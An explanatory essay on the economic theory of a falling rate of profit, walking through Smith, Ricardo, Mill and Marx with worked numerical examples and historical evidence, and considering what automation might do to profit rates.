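# The Tendency of the Rate of Profit to Fall, and What It Implies for Automation

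## What the rate of profit is and what it means for it to fall

The rate of profit is a year's profit divided by the capital invested to earn it. Economists calculate it for single firms and for whole economies, where they call it the general rate. From the late eighteenth century on, many believed that the general rate tends to fall as a country accumulates capital. Adam Smith, the Scottish founder of classical economics, thought the cause was competition as capital grows. David Ricardo, a generation later, blamed expensive food, which pushes up wages. Karl Marx blamed machinery, because firms that replace workers with machines use less labour, which in his theory is the source of all profit.

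Marx's version has to explain how many firms, each raising its own profit, could end up lowering the rate for all of them. A firm automates, handing to machines or software the work that people used to do, because it expects to make more money. Marx acknowledged the difficulty. "No capitalist ever voluntarily introduces a new method of production" that lowers his rate of profit, he wrote in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, which his collaborator Friedrich Engels edited from the manuscripts and published in 1894. He answered, in outline, that the first firm to adopt a cheaper method earns extra profit by still selling at close to the old price. Then its rivals copy the method, the price drops, and the general rate of profit settles lower than before. Economists still dispute whether that last step follows.

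### Profit share and output-capital ratio

A little algebra splits the rate of profit into two parts:

profit / capital = (profit / output) × (output / capital)

Output here means the income an economy produces in a year, minus the materials it used up and the wear on its machines. Output cancels on the right-hand side, so the equation holds in any economy and under any theory of where profit comes from. Profit divided by output is called the profit share, and output divided by capital is called the output-capital ratio.

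Suppose an economy produces an output of 100 with a capital of 200. Owners receive 30 in profit and workers receive 70 in wages. The profit share is 30% and the output-capital ratio is 0.5, so the rate of profit is 15%. After some years of heavy investment, output has grown to 150 and capital to 500, with 60 going to profit and 90 to wages. The profit share has risen to 40%, but the output-capital ratio has fallen to 0.3, so the rate of profit has fallen to 12%.

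The mass of profit, meaning the total amount, has doubled, the profit share has risen by ten percentage points, and the wage bill is larger. The rate of profit has still fallen, because capital grew by a factor of two and a half while profit only doubled. Much depends on what the machines cost. If the same equipment had been worth 400 instead of 500, the rate would have stayed at 15%, and at 300 it would have risen to 20%.

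The rate of profit also can never exceed the output-capital ratio, because owners cannot take more than the whole output. In the later year of the example, owners who paid no wages at all would earn 150 on 500, or 30%. If the output-capital ratio kept falling towards zero, the rate of profit would eventually fall towards zero too, however much the profit share rose. Whether the ratio does keep falling is an empirical question.

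### Margins, interest, shares and marginal returns

In ordinary talk, people call several other percentages the rate of profit, most commonly the profit margin, which is profit divided by sales. Engels illustrated the difference in a chapter he wrote himself for *Capital Vol. III Part I*. Two firms each spend 200 a year and make a profit of 40, so both have sales of 240 and a margin of about 17%. But one gets its money back from customers twice a year and needs to tie up only 100, while the other gets it back once and ties up 200, so their rates of profit are 40% and 20%. A grocer with a thin margin can likewise earn a high rate of profit by selling stock quickly.

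The interest rate is what a lender charges on a loan, and interest is only one part of profit. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* Marx imagined a general rate of profit of 50%, with 20 points going to the industrialist, 10 to the lender and 20 to the landlord. If the general rate halves to 25%, each might lose half, but they could also end up with 8, 4 and 13, in which case the lender has lost more than half and the landlord only about a third. A change in one part is therefore poor evidence of how the whole has changed. Marx warned in *Capital Vol. III* against using interest rates in place of profit rates to compare countries at different stages of development, though interest rates are much easier to look up. An Indian peasant in debt to a usurer might hand over his entire surplus as interest, along with part of what would have been his wage, so the high rate he pays has little to do with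 the profitability of industry.

The return on shares depends on what the buyer paid for them. Suppose a firm has 500 invested and makes 60 a year, so its rate of profit is 12%. Investors who like its prospects may pay 1,000 for all of its shares. Even if the firm pays out all its profit, they get only 6% on their money. If the shares then rise to 1,200 by the end of the year, the same investors have made 26%, though the firm's profit has not changed.

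The marginal return is the extra output or income from one more unit of capital, whereas the rate of profit is an average over all the capital in use. *Capital Vol. III Part III* also gives a numerical example of the difference. A country's capital grows from 1,000 to 1,500, but total profit stays at 100. The average rate falls from 10% to 6⅔%, while the return on the extra 500 is zero. If profit spreads evenly over all capital, though, the investor who supplied the 500 still collects 33⅓ a year, at the expense of the older owners. An investment can therefore pay the investor while adding nothing to total profit, which makes the puzzle about automation somewhat less strange.

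(In the earlier example, 300 of new capital came with 30 of new profit, or 10%. Economists would not call that a marginal return in the strict sense, because a marginal return holds the labour force and the technique fixed, and there both may have changed.)

The general rate is an average over industries whose own rates of profit may differ widely. In *Capital Vol. III Part II*, Marx listed five industries, each with a capital of 100, that earn 20%, 30%, 40%, 15% and 5% before competition levels their rates. Together they make a profit of 110 on a capital of 500, which is a general rate of 22%. If half the capital in the industry earning 40% moved to the one earning 5%, and each industry kept its old rate, the general rate would fall to 18.5%.

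### Marx's terms, with one cotton mill

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx divided a firm's capital into two parts. Constant capital, c, is money spent on machines, buildings and materials. Variable capital, v, is money spent on wages. Surplus value, s, is the value workers add beyond their wages. For present purposes, it equals profit before interest and rent.

In Marx's labour theory of value, a commodity's value depends on the labour time normally needed to make it, including the labour that went into its materials and machines. Machines, in this theory, pass on to the product only the value they lose through wear, so all new value comes from workers, and profit is the part of that new value they are not paid for. One can reject this theory and still use c, v and s as names for sums of money.

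Marx gave the example of a spinning mill with 10,000 spindles. He got the figures for a week in April 1871 from a Manchester spinner and assumed some items, such as the cost of the machinery. That week the mill used up £378 of constant capital: £342 of cotton, £20 of wear on the machines, £10 of coal, gas and oil, and £6 of rent. It paid £52 in wages and sold the yarn for £510, which left a surplus of £80.

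To get from there to a rate of profit one needs the whole capital tied up in the business, which is much more than a week's spending. Engels worked it out in *Capital Vol. III Part I*, putting the machinery at £10,000 and assuming another £2,500 of working capital. Fifty-two weeks at £80 make £4,160 a year. The same mill therefore has four quite different percentages to its name:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
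|---|---|---|
| Rate of exploitation, s/v | £80 of surplus on £52 of wages | 154% |
| Profit share | £80 out of £132 of new value (£510 less £378) | 61% |
| Profit margin | £80 on £510 of sales | 16% |
| Rate of profit | £4,160 a year on £12,500 of capital | 33% |

Engels thought a 33% rate of profit was abnormally high. He attributed it to a moment when cotton was very cheap and yarn very expensive, and doubted that it could have lasted the year.

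The remaining ratio is the composition of capital, c/v, which can be measured in two ways. The mill's weekly spending gives £378 to £52, or about 7 to 1. The capital tied up in the mill gives £12,182 to £318, or about 38 to 1. The mill did not need to hold a year's wages at once. Engels reckoned that about £318 was enough, because sales recovered that sum about eight and a half times a year. A quoted figure for c/v is ambiguous unless the writer states which measure it uses.

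If the wage money turns over once a year, the rate of profit is s/(c + v), as *Capital Vol. III Part I* defines it. Dividing top and bottom by v gives

rate of profit = (s/v) / (c/v + 1)

The rate of profit rises as the rate of exploitation rises and falls as the composition of capital rises. A capital of 80c + 20v with a rate of exploitation of 100% earns 20%. If the capital shifts to 90c + 10v at the same rate of exploitation, it earns 10%. If the rate of exploitation also doubles, it earns 20% again. Much of the later debate about Marx is over which of these two ratios changes faster.

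The rate of profit can fall while the total mass of profit grows. In an example from *Capital Vol. III*, a country's workforce grows from two million to three, its wage bill from 2 million to 3 million, and its constant capital from 4 million to 15 million, while the rate of exploitation stays at 100%. The mass of profit rises from 2 million to 3 million, but the rate of profit falls from 33⅓% to 16⅔%.

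### What "tendency" means

In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx called his law of the falling rate of profit a tendency because its action is "checked, retarded, and weakened, by counteracting circumstances", and its effects stand out only in certain conditions and after long periods. He did not forecast that the rate would fall every year. Machinery had grown enormously over the previous thirty years, and he thought the real difficulty was to explain why the rate had not fallen further and faster. His explanation was that other forces, including longer working days and cheaper machines, counteract the fall.

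The tendency of the rate of profit to fall is a downward pressure that other forces may offset. The pressure can exist even when the rate isn't falling, just as a boat can have a leak but stay afloat for years because someone keeps bailing. One can check for the pressure without waiting for the rate to fall.

Some of Marx's followers went further. In *An American Looks at Karl Marx*, Blake accepted that harder exploitation of workers can keep the rate of profit from falling for a long time, and even raise it during a boom, but held that the law "can never be set aside". He compared it to the stone of Sisyphus, always pressing back down the hill. This claim is hard to test, because a fall in the rate can be credited to the law and a rise to offsetting forces that have temporarily prevailed. Without a limit on how long those forces can prevail, no series of figures could count against the claim.

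The theory becomes testable once its defenders commit themselves to each step of the argument. Marx's argument requires capital to grow faster than the new value that workers produce, which in the terms used above means a falling output-capital ratio. If that ratio held steady or rose over decades of heavy mechanisation, this would be evidence against him, even if the rate of profit fell over the same years for some other reason. Rising wages, for example, can also lower the rate of profit. If wages rise from 70 to 76 in the earlier economy with output of 100 and capital of 200, profit drops to 24 and the rate of profit to 12%, the same rate as in the mechanisation example, but the output-capital ratio does not change. Marx thought it absurd to explain the general fall by such wage squeezes, except in occasional cases, so a history made up of them would support Ricardo instead.

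The advances that put more machines beside each worker may also make machines cheaper and raise the profit share. If these effects reliably offset the downward pressure on the rate of profit, it is hard to see why the fall should be called a law and the forces offsetting it only counteracting influences. To show that the rate tends to fall, one has to show that the offsetting forces are weaker or that they run out.

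One decade of high or low profits is weak evidence of a long-run trend in the rate of profit, because profits drop in slumps and recover afterwards. The measured trend also depends on how one values old machines and which businesses one counts.

### Three outcomes for automation

Automation, by AI or anything else, could lower the rate of profit. This would happen if firms added computers and robots faster than output grew, as in the economy whose capital rose from 200 to 500, and the profit share did not rise enough to offset this.

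The rate of profit could also hold up if equipment became cheap or productive enough to keep the output-capital ratio from falling, or if the profit share rose enough to offset that fall as the wage bill shrank.

Profits could also concentrate in a few firms, and the general rate reveals little about this. Suppose the economy's 500 of capital earns 60, a rate of 12%. One firm with a capital of 100 might earn 40 of that, a rate of 40%, while all the others earn 20 on the remaining 400, a rate of 5%. This could happen with the average falling, steady or rising. Marx wrote in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that a larger mass of profit makes up for a lower rate only for big, established capitals, not for new ones. A capital of 1,000 earning 10% has 100 a year to reinvest, while a capital of 100 earning 20% has only 20. Income can also concentrate among people without any firm's rate changing, if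 a growing profit share goes to the few households that own most of the capital.

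## Competition, food prices and the minimum return: Smith, Ricardo and Mill

### Smith on competition

Adam Smith explained why profits fall in *Of the Profits of Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). "Stock" was his word for capital. When many rich merchants put their money into one trade, he argued, they compete with each other and the profit in that trade falls. If capital grows in every trade, the same competition must lower profit in all of them. Smith regarded lower profit as the natural effect of prosperity, although merchants complain that trade is decaying whenever their profits shrink.

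Smith thought nobody could measure the average rate of profit, since a merchant often cannot state even his own. He used interest rates as a stand-in, reasoning that people pay a lot to borrow where they can make a lot with the money. English law capped interest at 10% under Henry VIII, 8% under James I, 6% soon after the Restoration of 1660 and 5% under Queen Anne, and Smith believed the caps had followed the market down. By the mid-eighteenth century, people with good credit could borrow at between 3% and 5%. Meanwhile the country had grown richer and wages had risen. He found much the same pattern across countries. In Holland, which he considered richer than England for its size, the government borrowed at 2% and private people at 3%. In poorer Scotland, even people with the best credit seldom paid less than 5%, and farmers in Bengal paid 40% to 60%.

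Smith believed that China's economy had stopped growing long ago, so competition should have brought profit there to its lowest point, yet he had heard that interest was commonly 12%. He blamed China's laws, which let officials plunder small owners and so left the rich with monopolies and large profits. On Smith's account, then, accumulation lowers profit only where new capital can enter the profitable trades.

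The English evidence is weaker than it looks because people evaded the legal caps on interest, as Ricardo pointed out in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The cap stayed at 5% throughout the wars with France, but the government sometimes paid more than 6% on its loans, and private borrowers often paid more than 10%.

Smith also described a fall in profits in the American colonies that had little to do with competition between merchants. Wages and profits were both high there at first, because settlers had more land than they could farm and used only the best of it, near the sea and along navigable rivers. Once they had occupied that land, newcomers had to farm worse soil in worse places and made less profit. Ricardo built a theory on this idea, which Smith had covered in a few sentences.

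### What if all prices fall together?

Competition can lower profit in a single trade that attracts too much capital, but it is harder to see how it could lower profit in every trade. A clothier who spends £100 a year, £40 on materials and £60 on wages, and sells his cloth for £110 makes a profit of 10%. If new rivals push down the price of cloth alone by 5%, he takes in £104.50 and his profit drops to 4.5%. If every price falls by 5%, including wages, he spends £95 and takes in £104.50, so his profit is still 10%.

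John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, made this objection in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848): "when all things have fallen, nothing has really fallen, except nominally". He allowed one exception, when wages don't fall with prices. If the clothier's materials get 5% cheaper but his wage bill stays at £60, he spends £98 and makes a profit of £6.50, or about 6.6%. His workers can buy roughly 5% more with the same pay, so his profit is lower because real wages have risen.

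Ricardo had reached the same conclusion a generation earlier. He argued that accumulating capital would not permanently lower profit unless something permanently raised wages. He accepted that employers with more capital would bid against each other for workers, but he expected better pay to lead to larger families and eventually more workers, which would bring wages down again. He also did not think capital could run out of uses, because people who produce more have more to spend, and their wants have no limit.

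The objection holds against the idea that competition lowers profit by lowering prices. It is less damaging to Smith than Ricardo suggested, because Smith also had an explanation based on wages. In thriving towns, he wrote, owners of capital cannot find enough workmen, so they bid up wages and reduce their own profits. Mill found Smith's language "wavering and unsteady" but admitted that this reading was possible. Ricardo could call the effect temporary only because he assumed that workers have more children when their pay rises. If they do not, capital can outgrow the supply of workers permanently, and the effect on profits can last too.

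### Ricardo's corn example

Ricardo argued in *On Profits*, the sixth chapter of his *Principles* (first published in 1817), that the permanent cause of higher wages was the rising price of food. As capital grows, so does the number of workers, and they all need grain, chiefly wheat. Farmers have to cultivate worse land, or work the old land harder, so each additional bushel of wheat takes more labour to grow. The price of all wheat depends on the labour needed on the worst land in use, so the price rises. Workers cannot live without wheat, so money wages rise as well, and profits fall.

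According to Ricardo, employers can't maintain their profits by charging more. The manufacturer can't raise his prices, because his goods take no more labour to make than before. The farmer gets a higher price but gains nothing from it. On the worst land, he needs more labour to grow the same crop. On better land, he pays the difference to the landlord as rent, because other farmers would pay that much to have his fields.

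Ricardo's example starts with ten men who grow 180 quarters of wheat on land that pays no rent. At £4 a quarter, the crop sells for £720. Each man needs three quarters of wheat a year, costing £12, and spends another £12 on other things, so their wages total £240. The farmer keeps £480, a 16% return on his capital of £3,000. When the population grows, farmers cultivate worse land, which yields only 170 quarters for the same labour. The price rises in proportion, so ten men's crop on the worst land is again worth £720. The table continues the process, with Ricardo's shillings and pence converted to decimals.

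| Ten men's crop on the worst land | Price per quarter | Wages of ten men | Farmer's profit | Rate of profit | Rent on the best land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 quarters | £4.00 | £240 | £480 | 16% | none |
| 170 quarters | £4.23 | £247 | £473 | 15.7% | £42 |
| 160 quarters | £4.50 | £255 | £465 | 15.5% | £90 |
| 150 quarters | £4.80 | £264 | £456 | 15.2% | £144 |
| 140 quarters | £5.14 | £274 | £446 | 14.8% | £206 |
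| 36 quarters | £20.00 | £720 | £0 | 0% | £2,880 |

(The percentages are Ricardo's own. He dropped the second decimal instead of rounding.)

The whole table follows from one formula. If wheat costs *p* pounds a quarter, ten men need 10 × (3*p* + 12) pounds in wages, so

profit = 720 − 10 × (3*p* + 12) = 600 − 30*p*

Every extra pound on the price of wheat reduces the farmer's profit by £30, so at £20 he has no profit left. For that to happen, the yield of the worst land would have to fall by four-fifths. Between the first row and the fifth it falls by more than a fifth, which lowers the rate of profit by little more than one percentage point. Ricardo said he had chosen the numbers at random to illustrate the principle, so they don't show how fast the rate would fall in practice. He also thought the table understated the fall, because a farmer's capital consists partly of grain, hay and cattle,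 which become more expensive too. If the farmer's capital rose in value from £3,000 to £3,200, the rate of profit in the fifth row would be under 14%.

Leaving that revaluation aside, the ratio of output to capital does not change in this example, because the £720 that farmer and workers divide between them and the £3,000 of capital both stay the same. The rate of profit falls entirely because the profit share of the £720 drops from two-thirds to about 62%. In Marx's theory, by contrast, the output-capital ratio falls.

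Ricardo even expected the mass of profit to shrink eventually. A capital of £1,000,000 earning 7% brings in £70,000. If another £100,000 of savings pushes the rate down to 6%, the larger capital earns only £66,000. The country still produces more, but landlords and workers receive more than the whole increase. Workers' higher money wages leave them no better off because food costs more, so Ricardo concluded that only the landlords really gain.

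He did not expect any country to reach the last row, because people save in the hope of profit and would stop adding to capital long before profit reached zero.

### Mill's minimum rate and the stationary state

Mill took up this last point and asked how low profit can go before saving stops. He argued that in every country some minimum rate of profit is needed to persuade people to save and to put their savings to productive use. This minimum depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present, and on how safe their investments are. It falls as countries become more secure and their people more patient. Mill guessed that 3% or 4% was as good an inducement in the England of his day as 30% or 40% in Burma, or in England under King John. When profit reaches the minimum, capital stops growing, a condition economists called the stationary state. Production continues and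 still earns some profit, but people on average have no reason to add to the stock of capital.

Mill wrote that in an old, rich country the rate of profit is always "within, as it were, a hand's breadth of the minimum". Safe government bonds in England paid a little over 3%. As a thought experiment, he supposed that people would go on saving for as little as 1%, and that all their savings went into productive business at home, with no new inventions. If the population didn't grow, employers would compete for the same workers and wages would rise. If it did grow, food would become more expensive and wages would rise to cover it, as Ricardo argued. Mill thought that profit would fall to 1% within a few years in either case. His argument combines Smith's scarce workers with Ricardo's scarce land, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the population grows.

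In reality profit had not fallen to the minimum, and Mill gave four reasons.

Crises destroy capital. In a boom people sink money into mines, railways and factories that never pay, and in the slump that follows many live off their savings. Mill thought that low profits helped to cause the booms, because investors dissatisfied with 3% will listen to anyone who promises a higher return. But crises could not be the main reason, since England's capital was growing rapidly in spite of them.

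Improvements in production allow more capital to be invested before profits fall to the minimum, provided that they cheapen things workers buy and that workers do not keep the whole benefit. Cheaper lace or velvet does not raise the rate of profit, but it may lower the minimum return that savers will accept. Someone who can live as well on £500 a year as he used to on £1,000 has an easier goal to save for, and may accept a lower return.

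Cheap imports have the same effect as improvements. Foreign wheat lowers the cost of feeding workers, and foreign iron does so indirectly by making farm tools cheaper.

The last reason was the export of capital. Money sent to the colonies no longer lowers profits at home, and much of it goes into farms that send back cheap food. Mill believed this had been one of the main things keeping English profits up for many years. Profit at home would also not fall to the minimum while better returns were available elsewhere, because savers would send their money abroad first.

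Whether a country is within a hand's breadth of the minimum is hard to check, since Mill admitted that no one could say exactly what the minimum was. His best evidence was that a few years without a crisis were enough to lower interest rates and make businessmen complain that there was no money to be made, but easy credit could have much the same effects.

### What happened to Ricardo's forecast

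If Ricardo's mechanism had prevailed in Britain, landlords would have taken a growing share of national income while the rate of profit fell, but the reverse happened. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that land rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, while the rate of profit rose from 9.8% to 16.9%. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, had found a larger rise, from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Both calculated profit as what remains of national income after wages and rent, so any error in wages carries over into profit, and they disagree mainly about wages. Crafts used Allen's figures for rent, but other estimates he collected also show rent's share falling steeply.

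Profit did not rise steadily. In Crafts's series, the rate fell from 16% in 1810 to 12.9% in 1850 before recovering. But rent's share of income kept falling through those decades, so scarce land is unlikely to have caused the drop.

Most cheap foreign food came too late to explain Ricardo's failure. From 1815 the Corn Laws shut out foreign wheat whenever the British price was below 82½ shillings, or just over £4. Parliament repealed them in 1846, but even then food prices did not drop by much, according to *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, found that wheat became about 15% cheaper relative to meat, dairy and other pastoral goods between 1846 and 1871, as imports grew more than fivefold. Its relative price fell another 26% by 1901, when nearly all imported wheat came from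 the New World. On Crafts's figures, rent's share of income had already fallen to 12.5% by 1840, and that fall was about 70% of the whole decline.

British farmers did not become much more productive either. Maddison and Rehdanz, in *Total factor productivity growth in English agriculture*, estimated that farm productivity grew by only 0.1% to 0.2% a year between 1690 and 1914, so Ricardo had some reason to worry. Crafts estimated that, in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. In Britain, real wages rose by about 12% over those years.

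Part of the answer must lie outside farming. Allen found that real rents rose slowly, while national output grew faster. Manufactured goods such as cotton cloth also became much cheaper, which matters in Ricardo's example because workers spend half their wages on things other than wheat. At £5.14 a quarter, a man's wheat costs £15.43. If the price of his other purchases fell from £12 to £8.57, he could still live as before on £24, and the farmer's profit would stay at £480. Ricardo simplified the arithmetic by holding the price of those other goods fixed, which made his forecast more pessimistic.

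Later history suggests that his reasoning was better than his prediction. When American grain relieved the shortage of wheat land, landowners lost, as his theory implies. O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, found that cheaper grain lowered rents throughout Europe. In England and Wales, Heblich and colleagues estimated that by 1901 property values in places well suited to wheat had fallen 24% relative to places that were not.

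British workers' real wages also rose far more than Ricardo expected. Allen estimated that they grew 123% between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker grew 90%, yet the rate of profit was roughly stable from mid-century until the First World War. Ricardo's rule that profits fall when wages rise is consistent with most of this, because he measured wages by the labour needed to produce what workers buy. If a loaf and a shirt take half as much labour to make, workers can buy twice as many of each without their wages rising in Ricardo's sense.

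Ricardo singled out food because he thought producers could increase the supply of everything else "almost without limit". The same reasoning applies to any input whose supply producers cannot increase, as long as most production depends on it, directly or through wages, and it has no substitute. Its owners can collect a growing rent as other goods become more plentiful, and other investors earn lower profits as a result. Velvet is not such an input, because people can manage without it. Building land in a crowded city might be one, if employers have to pay workers enough to live there. The energy, land and minerals used in automated production might also meet these conditions.

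### Ricardo on machinery

None of this made machines a cause of falling profit. In *On Profits* Ricardo wrote that better machinery helps hold back the fall, because it can make workers' necessities cheaper. He also believed for most of his career that machines were good for workers, and told the House of Commons in 1819 that they did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind two years later, in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles*.

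In the new chapter, Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10%. One year he sets half of the workers to building a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself, so only £5,500 remains for next year's wages. His capital is still £20,000 (the old £7,000, the machine and the £5,500), and if it still earns him 10% he has lost nothing. But he can now employ well under half as many people. Ricardo said his earlier mistake was to assume that whenever the income of capitalists and landlords grows, the total product that supports workers must also grow.

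Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He argued that in practice inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings rather than money that was paying wages. Cheaper goods would help capitalists save more and eventually hire more, and a country that rejected machines would lose capital to other countries. The economist J. R. McCulloch was more optimistic. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts his 1821 argument that machines lower prices, lower prices increase demand, and the expanding industry takes displaced workers back.

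The cotton industry had already provided examples for both sides. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, handloom weaving expanded and absorbed many of the displaced spinners. Then the power loom arrived, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. They suspect that the weavers' distress and protests changed Ricardo's mind, because he had rejected the theoretical argument when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. Nobody has found direct proof of this.

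Ricardo argued that expensive food raises wages, and that high wages give employers a reason to buy machines. In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu (2025) contrasts this with Marx's view that mechanisation itself lowers the rate of profit. Marx criticised Ricardo in *Theories of Surplus Value* for ignoring constant capital. Ricardo briefly considered complete mechanisation in a letter of June 1821, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, where he observed that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do everything workers did. In the published chapter, he ruled this out because he thought people would always have to build the machines and help to run them.

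## Marx's argument: machines replace the labour that profit comes from

Ricardo thought that machines slow the fall in the rate of profit by making food and clothing cheaper, but Marx thought that they cause it. In chapter 13 of *Capital Vol. III*, Marx claimed to have solved the puzzle of why the rate falls, which had occupied economists since Adam Smith. He argued that profit comes from labour, and that competition makes firms spend a growing share of their capital on machines and materials instead of wages, so profit shrinks relative to the capital invested.

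### Why only labour adds value

Marx began from his labour theory of value, in which only living labour, the work people do now, adds new value. A worker who needs five hours' worth of goods a day, and works for ten, gives his employer five hours for nothing. On Marx's account, an employer can't get unpaid labour from a machine. When a weaving firm buys a loom, it pays for all the labour that went into it, including the builders' unpaid labour, which is the source of the loom maker's profit. A loom that cost £100 therefore adds only £100 to the value of the cloth over its lifetime.

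Most economists outside the Marxian tradition reject this premise. Part of the argument can hold without it if capital grows faster than output for some other reason.

### Why firms spend more on machines and materials

A firm that makes its goods more cheaply than its rivals earns extra profit, so every firm looks for ways to get more output from each worker. Some of these cost almost nothing. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13*, an online commentary on Marx's text, gives cooperation and the division of labour as examples. But reorganising the same people with the same tools can raise output only so much, and then the firm has to buy machines.

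A firm will buy a machine only if it saves more in wages than it adds to other costs. Suppose a machine saves fivepence in wages on each shirt and adds threepence in other costs. The firm gains twopence per shirt, and the ratio of constant to variable capital in each shirt, c/v, goes up. The ratio also rises because more productive workers use more materials, which are constant capital too. A spinner with a faster machine, for example, gets through more cotton in a day.

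Marx accepted that machines and cotton become cheaper as industry advances, so constant capital grows more slowly in value than in physical quantity. He still expected its value to grow faster than wages. In a manuscript that *Reading Capital* quotes, he observed that each part of a machine gets cheaper, but firms replace single tools with whole systems. A mechanical stocking frame holds thousands of needles, for example, while a hand knitter uses a few.

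Reading Capital add an argument about raw materials. If labour becomes twice as productive in every industry, a spinner works up twice as much cotton, but each pound of cotton takes half as much labour to grow. The value of the cotton he uses in a day has not changed. The goods he lives on also take half as much labour to make, so if he buys no more of them than before, his wage has halved in value. For materials and wages alone, c/v has doubled. (His employer's surplus has grown as well, so a higher c/v doesn't settle what happens to the rate of profit.)

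### From 66⅔% to 20%

In Marx's main example, 100 workers earn £100 a week in total. They work half of each day for themselves and half for their employer, so they add £200 of new value a week, of which £100 is surplus. The number of workers, their wages and the surplus stay the same while constant capital grows. Marx did not include the last column, which shows the output-capital ratio if one treats his week as a year.

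| Constant capital, c | Wages, v | Surplus, s | Rate of profit, s/(c + v) | New value divided by capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £100 | £100 | 66⅔% | 1.33 |
| £100 | £100 | £100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| £200 | £100 | £100 | 33⅓% | 0.67 |
| £300 | £100 | £100 | 25% | 0.50 |
| £400 | £100 | £100 | 20% | 0.40 |

The profit share is 50% in every row, so the falling output-capital ratio accounts for the whole drop.

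The earlier formula for the rate of profit, (s/v) / (c/v + 1), gives the same result. In the table s/v is always 1, so the rate of profit is 1 divided by (c/v + 1). When c is £400, c/v is 4 and the rate is one-fifth. Each further £100 of constant capital lowers the rate by less. Going from £100 to £200 lowers it by nearly 17 percentage points, and going from £300 to £400 lowers it by five.

None of this proves that constant capital grows this way. Marx simply asserted that his series expressed "the actual tendency of capitalist production".

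He also thought the rate of profit could fall even while employers exploited their workers harder, and he compared two countries to show it. In the less developed one, a capital of 100 consists of 20c + 80v and employs 80 workers, who spend two-thirds of the day working for themselves. They produce a surplus of 40, so the rate of profit is 40%. In the more developed country, a capital of 100 consists of 80c + 20v and employs 20 workers, who spend only half the day working for themselves. The rate of exploitation is twice as high (100% instead of 50%), but the surplus is only 20, so the rate of profit is 20%. The formula alone doesn't establish whether harder exploitation and cheaper equipment could offset the fall indefinitely.

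### How the first firm gains and the rest lose

*Capital Vol. III Part III* shows what a firm considers when deciding whether to buy machines that replace the labour profit comes from. In an example that Engels worked up from Marx's notes, an article costs 20 shillings to make: ½s. for wear on the machinery, 17½s. for materials and 2s. for wages. The workers add a surplus of 2s., so the article sells for 22s. and the firm makes 10% on its costs.

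Someone then invents a machine that halves the labour but trebles the wear. The article now contains less labour, so its value falls to 21s., but it still costs the firm 20s. because the extra shilling of wear cancels the shilling saved in wages. The firm has no reason to buy the machine, particularly if that means scrapping its existing equipment. Engels argued that because a firm saves money only on the labour it pays for, it will turn down some machines that save labour overall.

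If the new machine instead only doubles the wear, to 1s, the cost drops to 19½s. The table shows what happens to one article from there, assuming other industries mechanise to the same degree.

| | Cost | Price | Profit | Profit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 20s. | 22s. | 2s. | 10% |
| First firm with the new machine | 19½s. | 22s. | 2½s. | 12.8% |
| Everyone uses the new machine | 19½s. | 20½s. | 1s. | 5.1% |
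| A firm that keeps the old method | 20s. | 20½s. | ½s. | 2.5% |

The first firm sells at the old price, or slightly below it to win customers, and makes more than before. Its rivals copy the machine, and competition brings the price down to the article's new value of 20½s. Every firm then earns about half the original 10% rate, but none can restore that rate by giving up its machine, because the old method is now even less profitable. Marx therefore considers the fall in the general rate "wholly independent of the will of the capitalist".

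The table holds the cost of materials and the money wage fixed, though mechanisation in other industries would make materials and workers' necessities cheaper. Much of the later criticism of Marx is about what happens when those costs fall too.

### How competition spreads the surplus

If profit comes only from labour, industries with many workers and few machines should be the most profitable, but on the whole they are not. Marx's explanation in *Capital Vol. III Part II* was that investors move their capital from industries with low returns to those with high ones. Extra output lowers prices where capital arrives, and shortages raise them where it leaves. This continues until each industry's price covers its costs plus the average profit on all the capital invested in it, which Marx called the price of production.

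Marx illustrated his argument with the five industries described earlier, whose profit rates range from 5% to 40% and average 22%. They differ only in how they divide their capital of 100 between constant capital and wages.

| Capital | Surplus its workers produce | Cost of the goods | Value of the goods | Price of production | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80c + 20v | 20 | 70 | 90 | 92 | +2 |
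| 70c + 30v | 30 | 81 | 111 | 103 | −8 |
| 60c + 40v | 40 | 91 | 131 | 113 | −18 |
| 85c + 15v | 15 | 55 | 70 | 77 | +7 |
| 95c + 5v | 5 | 15 | 20 | 37 | +17 |

(The costs differ because each industry wears out a different part of its machinery in a year.)

The most mechanised industry makes a profit of 22, though its own workers produce a surplus of only 5. The other 17 comes from industries with more workers, which have to sell below value. Across all the industries, the gains add up to 26 and so do the losses, so the total surplus stays the same. Marx compared capitalists to shareholders in a single company, each drawing a dividend in proportion to his investment.

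This sharing also helps explain why firms ignore their effect on the general rate. Suppose the industry with 60c + 40v mechanises until it has 95c + 5v. Its workers now produce 35 less surplus, so the total falls from 110 to 75 and the general rate drops from 22% to 15%. But the owners in that industry lose only 7 of the 35, and the owners in the other four industries lose the rest.

A highly automated firm can therefore earn a good profit without contradicting Marx. He expected competition to even out profit rates between industries, so comparing those rates can't test his law. Testing it requires looking at the general rate of profit and the ratio of new value to capital.

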